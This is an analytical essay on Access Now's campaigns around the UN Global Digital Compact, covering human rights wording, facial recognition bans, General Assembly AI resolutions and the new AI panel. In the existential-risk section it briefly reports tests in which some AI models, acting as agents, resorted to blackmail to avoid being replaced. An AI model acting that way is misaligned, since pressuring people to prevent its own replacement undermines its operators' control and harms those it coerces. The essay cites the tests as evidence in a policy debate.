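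Access Now did not get its request that companies always consult civil society when they assess their products. In the zero draft, states called on companies to "incorporate human rights law and principles" into their technologies. In the later texts, states use the softer wording "respect international human rights and principles", which is less exact about the source of the duty. But they also ask companies to take measures to prevent and mitigate abuses, which the zero draft had not spelled out.

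Micek is right that the language on big technology companies "could have been stronger", but its main weakness is that it leaves action to the companies. Paragraph 25 only makes a request of them, with no regulator to check whether they comply. Elsewhere in Revision 3, states called on companies to develop their own "industry accountability frameworks", although in consultation with governments and others and with public reports that outsiders could audit. Paragraph 23(b) is firmer because states themselves commit to oversight and remedy mechanisms. A campaigner who wants a national law on due diligence would do better to cite paragraph 23(b) than paragraph 25.

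### Gender and cybersecurity

Two of Micek's other criticisms do not match the text well. He told CIVICUS that the Compact "did not recognise technology-enabled gender-based violence as a critical risk". But in paragraph 8(d), states say their cooperation will counter and eliminate such violence. In paragraph 30 they say they "must urgently" address it, which is among the strongest wording in the Compact, and in paragraph 31(e) they promise to develop ways to measure it.

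Micek had a stronger case when he added that the Compact does not acknowledge how online abuse drives women and girls away from online spaces. The July brief was also more precise, objecting that the reference to preventing this violence had been removed. The drafts confirm this. In the principle on gender equality, "prevent and eliminate" in Revision 2 became "counter and eliminate" in Revision 3. The change modestly weakens the text, because prevention means acting before the harm, while a government can counter violence mainly by prosecuting it afterwards.

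Micek also said that cybersecurity "was removed at the last minute". In paragraph 20 of Revision 2, states called for "robust cyber-security standards and capacity". In Revision 3, more than ten weeks before the summit, the co-facilitators replaced the term with "safe, secure and resilient functioning of digital systems, networks and data". The adopted paragraph also omits the word but keeps much of the substance.

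He made a better, broader point that the Compact did not fully reflect more than a decade of UN work on how international law, including human rights law, applies in cyberspace. Paragraph 20 belongs to the objective on the digital economy, and its stated purposes are commercial transactions and trustworthy online environments. It does not connect secure systems with the safety of a journalist or an activist whose phone has been hacked.

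### Whether the Compact lowers the standard

Access Now's central worry was about later use of the text. In its guide, Access Now warned that a disappointing Compact "could set a dangerous precedent" for existing human rights law and norms, and that a "lowest-common-denominator exercise" could slow or reverse progress. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Once states adopt a text, governments can cite it as agreed language in later negotiations.
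2. If the new text is weaker than older ones, governments that want less protection can cite it as the current standard.
3. The Compact is weaker than older UN texts on human rights online.
4. The Compact therefore puts existing norms at risk.

Weak wording in the Compact can matter even though the text is non-binding. The Compact does not change the legal obligations of a state that has ratified a human rights treaty, and anyone can still quote earlier resolutions. But most of those resolutions are non-binding too. If they have helped campaigners by shaping what governments expect of one another, a later non-binding text can weaken those expectations. The Compact may even carry more political weight than a resolution of the Human Rights Council, which has 47 members, because world leaders adopted it at a summit.

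A better reply concerns the third premise. In paragraph 8(c), states base the whole Compact on international law, "including international human rights law", and say that people's rights need the same protection online and offline. They promise in paragraph 22 to uphold human rights law throughout the life cycle of digital technologies, and in paragraph 23 they apply it to national legislation. Together, these provisions make it hard to present the Compact as a general retreat from human rights.

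The joint statement published by ARTICLE 19 acknowledged the life-cycle commitment but still found that states' obligations under human rights law were "not sufficiently robust nor consistently mainstreamed", almost exactly what the July brief had said about Revision 3. The signatories wanted these obligations repeated throughout the text because governments that cut off networks or spy on critics rarely concede that they are breaking human rights law, and a specific rule leaves them less room to argue than a general promise to obey that law.

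The argument is also a prediction, and Access Now gave no example of a government using the Compact in this way. Its guide compared the danger with the UN cybercrime treaty, but the parallel is imperfect because a treaty, unlike the Compact, binds the states that join it. A later resolution that copied the Compact's clause in place of a stronger one would be better evidence.

The risk that delegates will use the Compact to argue for weaker language varies by topic. A delegate who wants weaker language on shutdowns can now quote a clause that does not condemn them, mention partial disruptions or set tests for other restrictions. Paragraph 23(a) would make the same argument harder on surveillance, but the Compact contains nothing that would do so on encryption.

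## AI uses that cannot be squared with human rights

Access Now's third main complaint was that states used the Compact to manage the risks of AI without giving up any use of it. The complaint assumes that safeguards can fix some harmful uses but not others. A bank whose credit-scoring model discriminates because of unrepresentative training data can correct the model and let rejected customers appeal. Access Now argues that other uses violate rights even when the software works as intended. Its main example is facial recognition that identifies people as they move through public places. If Access Now is right, testing and oversight only make an unlawful practice look respectable, and governments should end the practice.

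### Two General Assembly resolutions

The wording Access Now wanted was already in resolution 78/213, *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies*, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2023. Czechia had submitted it with Mexico, South Africa, the Maldives and the Netherlands, according to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In the preamble, states recognised that certain applications of new digital technologies "are not compatible with international human rights law". In paragraph 20(b), they called on governments and others "to refrain from or cease" using AI applications that are impossible to operate in compliance with that law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights.

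The sentence then adds the condition "unless and until the adequate safeguards" are in place, which makes the apparent ban closer to a moratorium. The condition makes little sense for a use that is impossible to operate lawfully, since no safeguard could make it lawful, so it must mainly apply to uses that pose undue risks.

In its feedback of 8 March 2024, Access Now proposed this call for the Compact's commitment on AI, but quoted it without the condition that followed. A government that wanted to keep a disputed system would have cited that condition.

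Less than two weeks later, Access Now had a better text to cite. On 21 March, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), without a vote. In paragraph 5, the Assembly repeated the call without the condition about safeguards, so a campaigner against police surveillance would do better to cite this resolution. But it covers only AI "in the non-military domain". A campaigner against military AI would do better to cite resolution 78/213, which has no such limit.

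The joint July brief published by ECNL confused the two resolutions. It cited paragraph 5 of resolution 78/213, which is about violence and abuse in digital contexts, but the call to give up AI uses incompatible with human rights is in paragraph 20(b) of that resolution and paragraph 5 of the other. The brief also went further than both resolutions. It called for the Compact to "commit" states and technology companies to giving up incompatible uses, where the Assembly had only called on them to do so, and to cover all new digital technologies rather than AI alone.

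### Facial recognition in public places

In the March feedback, Access Now asked for a ban on government use of facial recognition and other remote biometric recognition in public places, where it enables mass surveillance or discriminatory targeting. It wanted no exception for police, border control, counter-terrorism or security agencies. Agencies would not be allowed to get around the ban by using data from private systems, and companies would not be allowed to run such systems in places open to the public. The ban would not affect phones that unlock when they recognise their owner.

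Copying the Assembly's wording would not have achieved this, because neither resolution names a use that states should give up. A government that scans crowds could say that its system complies with human rights law, and the clause does not specify who would decide. The government could also cite paragraph 20(d) of resolution 78/213, where states asked for safeguards on biometric identity programmes, so they evidently thought that at least some uses of biometrics were manageable.

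In resolution 54/21, the UN Human Rights Council named facial recognition as a technology likely to result in discrimination, but it linked the danger particularly to the data used, which supports improving the data as much as banning the technology. The commentary in Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Resolution 54/21 on the Right to privacy in the digital age* welcomes the resolution's stronger language on remote biometric surveillance, but goes further and calls on governments to prohibit remote identification in publicly accessible spaces.

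The Assembly's clause would not itself have shut down any surveillance cameras, but it would still have been worth having. World leaders would have accepted that some AI uses cannot be made compatible with human rights, and campaigners could then have argued over which ones.

Access Now justifies the ban by saying that, according to experts, no safeguards "could ever fully eliminate the threat". This is not enough, because human rights law allows restrictions that are lawful, necessary and proportionate, even if some threat to privacy remains. Access Now needs to argue that identifying people en masse in public always fails those tests.

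There is a good case for the stronger claim. To find one face in a crowd, a facial recognition system has to examine everyone who passes, nearly all of whom the police have no reason to suspect. People who know a camera can identify them may also stay away from a protest or a place of worship, even if nobody checks the footage. More accurate software would reduce wrongful arrests but make this problem worse.

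Many regulators prefer strict conditions to a ban. Data protection authorities from around the world agreed on six principles for facial recognition in 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Global data privacy regulators set resolution on facial recognition at annual meeting*. Organisations using the technology should have a clear legal basis, show that the use is reasonable, necessary and proportionate, assess its effect on human rights and be open with the people affected. A proposal published by T20 Brasil, part of a network of think tanks that advises the G20, draws on Access Now's work on biometrics but recommends a framework for public-sector use that would balance innovation with rights. The European Union's AI Act restricts police use of real-time recognition in public but allows exceptions, including searches for missing people and for suspects in serious crimes.

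Access Now's proposed ban would stop police from using facial recognition to look for a kidnapped child in a railway station, even if a judge let them search for only one face for a few hours and the system immediately deleted every face that did not match. Such a search would intrude little on each passer-by and might save a life. The best defence of the ban is that a city has to install the cameras and software before the emergency, and they will still be there when a later government wants to use them for something less urgent.

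The strength of this reply depends on who enforces the limits. A narrow exception seems defensible where courts are independent and willing to refuse the police. Where the government controls the courts, an exception for security agencies would leave very little of the rule. A UN text has to work in both kinds of country, so the case for a ban without exceptions is stronger in the Compact than in the law of any one democracy.

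### The AI chapter of the Compact

The co-facilitators must have known the Assembly's wording, since their countries, Sweden and Zambia, both sponsored the draft that became resolution 78/265. But the zero draft, published eleven days after states adopted the resolution, contained no call to refrain from or cease any use of AI. Revisions 2 and 3 and the adopted Compact don't contain one either.

| Subject | Zero draft | Revision 2 | Adopted Compact |
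|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based approach | Not mentioned | 48: for emerging technologies | 50: for AI |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | 43: "commit to adhere" to it | 50: "taking into account" | 52: "taking into account" |
| Military uses | 49(b): AI safety standards limited to non-military uses | 49: efforts on trustworthy AI limited to non-military uses | 4: whole Compact limited to the non-military domain |
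| Scientific panel | 49(a): reports every six months, with early warning | 54(a): annual reports | 56(a): no reporting schedule |
| Dialogue on AI governance | 49(b): experts from government and outside it | 54(b): states, with input from others | 56(b): governments and all relevant stakeholders |

In UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI, member states agreed that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. The zero draft of the compact committed states to adhere to that recommendation, so they would have accepted a limit on these uses without having to negotiate a new list. A later draft committed them only to take the recommendation into account, which removed this indirect limit. Access Now and its co-signatories did not raise this point in July.

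A risk-based approach applies stricter rules where AI could do more harm. It can include bans, as in the EU's AI Act, which has a category of unacceptable practices above its high-risk systems. The Compact has no such category. Access Now could reasonably object to that, but the omission isn't a good reason to reject risk-based regulation altogether.

Other changes made the chapter less ambitious. Digital Watch reported that in Revision 1 the co-facilitators changed the objective from governing emerging technologies to enhancing their "international governance". The zero draft included a global AI fund with a target of 100 million US dollars at launch. Revision 2 kept the fund but dropped the figure, and by Revision 3 states were only inviting the Secretary-General to develop financing options. The adopted commitments, which appear on ITU's page *Enhance international governance of artificial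 intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, kept a promise of "robust human oversight" in paragraph 55(d), but did not identify any system as unacceptable even with oversight.

Paragraph 4 of the Compact limits it to the non-military domain, which excludes AI targeting and other battlefield uses. Revision 3 introduced this limit and also removed a reference to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, from paragraph 5. States can say that they discuss weapons elsewhere at the UN and that humanitarian law binds them anyway, which is a fair reason to leave weapons out of an agreement on digital cooperation. But the Compact does not define "non-military", which could cause disputes over surveillance systems that an army and a police force share.

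The signatories of the July brief asked for the stages of an AI system's life cycle to follow the list in resolution 78/265. Revision 2 had only four stages, but Revision 3, dated eight days before the brief, already had all eleven in paragraph 8(i), from "pre-design" to "decommissioning". The adopted Compact also has all eleven in that paragraph, but the brief did not cause the change.

The list also makes it less likely that the co-facilitators accidentally left out the call to stop using some AI systems. They evidently took Revision 3's description of an AI system's life cycle from resolution 78/265, or a text based on it, and the resolution contains that call.

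### Exemptions, industry and existential risk

Access Now explained its wider view of AI policy in *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* (2024). The essay dates from autumn 2024. It describes the September report by the UN's advisory body on AI as "just released" and the February 2025 summit in Paris as upcoming.

Access Now objected most strongly to exemptions. It criticized the EU's AI Act for failing to ban the most dangerous uses and for exempting police and migration authorities from transparency rules. It was equally critical of the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, pointing out that Israel had signed it while using AI targeting systems in Gaza. Rules that exempt the agencies with the most power over people leave out many of the worst cases. But Access Now did not distinguish between exemptions from the law and exemptions from publishing details of an investigation,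 which are easier to defend.

The essay also blamed industry lobbying for weaker obligations and said that some had wanted the European treaty to exclude private companies by default. It gave no comparable example from the Compact, so it is not evidence that companies kept the call to stop AI uses incompatible with human rights out of the text.

Access Now also criticised people who work on existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future. It associated many of them with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In its view, their approach is "radically utilitarian" and diverts attention from surveillance, abuse and other present harms to "science fiction risks that will never materialize".

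People who work on these risks can reply that caring about human survival does not require being a utilitarian. The right to life is a human right, and a government that ignored a credible threat to everyone's life would fail to protect it. The threat does not have to be likely, since governments prepare for pandemics and nuclear accidents without expecting one in any given year.

Access Now's claim that the risks "will never materialize" is the weakest part of the essay. Access Now gave no argument for the claim, and later evidence makes it harder to justify. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic reported tests in which models from several developers worked as agents in simulated companies. Some of the models resorted to blackmail when it was the only way to avoid being replaced. The scenarios were artificial and Anthropic had seen no such case in real use, so the tests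 do not show that a catastrophe is likely, but they mean that concern about models acting against their operators is no longer based only on fiction.

The drafts of the Compact do not support the argument about distraction, although it is more reasonable. Ministers and journalists have limited time, and a company that talks about distant dangers may face fewer questions about its current products. But in this negotiation states weakened the provisions on both human rights and AI safety, so human rights did not lose out to safety. The zero draft included early warnings from the scientific panel and a place for government AI safety institutes in the dialogue, which would have interested people worried about catastrophic risks. Neither provision survived, although Revision 3 still called for AI standards that uphold safety and human rights.

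The drafts fit much better with another point in the essay, where Access Now wrote that the "understandable desire" to share the benefits of AI fairly also takes attention away from its harms. States gave four consecutive paragraphs of Revision 3 to partnerships, training, computing power and investment for developing countries. Governments with little access to AI had good reasons to ask for this, but those paragraphs give no guidance on which systems a country should refuse to buy.

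Both camps could have supported a clause calling for an end to the use of AI that poses "undue risks to the enjoyment of human rights", since it covers a system that might kill large numbers of people as well as one that tracks protesters. They would still have disagreed about which systems met that description, as would governments.

### The AI panel and the dialogue

In the essay, Access Now asked the UN to expand on its consensus resolutions by defining which AI uses are incompatible with human rights, such as biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing, and taking steps to prohibit them. In March 2025, the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain circulated draft rules for the Compact's two new AI bodies. Access Now, six other organisations and three individuals replied on 4 April in ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025).

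The signatories objected mainly to government control of the scientific panel. Under the draft, the panel would have an expert committee and an advisory committee elected by the General Assembly. The signatories feared that the elected committee could "mediate or neutralise" the experts' findings, since the draft did not specify how much say it would have over them. They also wanted members to keep disclosing their financial and personal interests after their appointment.

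The signatories found only one mention of human rights in the whole draft, in a paragraph on the dialogue. They found nothing on high-risk uses such as predictive policing or emotion recognition, and no defined role for OHCHR. The draft named only the UN's digital office, the ITU and UNESCO as sources of staff support. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, the wording was "including in" those three, so OHCHR could have helped too, but it would have depended on an invitation, which is a weaker position than having a mandate.

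The letter also shows that Access Now's aims were in tension. The signatories said that states should not use the dialogue to "further regulate AI through intergovernmental negotiated outcomes", because other UN bodies already dealt with regulation. This protects the dialogue from becoming another closed negotiation, but also prevents it from agreeing on a list of prohibited uses. At most, the dialogue can help build support for a list that states would have to adopt elsewhere.

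The General Assembly settled the rules in August 2025 in resolution 79/325. It replaced the two committees with a single panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. This met the signatories' objection to having an elected committee between the experts and the public, although states kept the final say over membership.

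The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had led resolution 78/265 two years earlier, voted against it. This weakens Access Now's campaign, which relies on agreed language, because a government that once sponsored that language no longer supports the UN's work on the subject.

The signatories had more success with the location of the dialogue. The March draft put the first meeting in New York in September 2025, which they considered risky for civil society from poorer countries. They asked for somewhere safer and more inclusive, such as Geneva, and the dialogue opened there the following July. The second meeting is due in New York in 2027.

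### The call returns in the WSIS review

Access Now tried again to get the call into a UN text during the WSIS+20 review. In its *Oral Statement* (2025), delivered in New York on 29 July, O'Brien asked for the coming zero draft to tell states and others to refrain from or cease using AI that cannot comply with human rights law. This time she relied on resolution 78/265, the first Assembly resolution devoted to AI, which makes the call without the condition about safeguards. She also asked for explicit references to human rights treaties.

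The zero draft of the review named several treaties in paragraph 78 but did not include the call in the form campaigners wanted. In a joint statement, the Global Digital Rights Coalition for WSIS, whose 25 members included Access Now, and the Global Digital Justice Forum welcomed the treaty references and asked for later drafts to include the call. The two groups wanted the text to say that states are "legally obligated" to take a precautionary approach and give up technologies that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights law, "as committed to by States" in resolutions 78/213 and 78/265.

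That overstates what states had agreed. In both resolutions they "call upon" governments to act, which creates no legal obligation, and the calls concern AI rather than all digital technologies. A state that has ratified a human rights treaty is already legally bound not to use technology in ways that violate it, so the treaties named in paragraph 78 gave the campaigners a stronger basis for their demand than the resolutions they cited.
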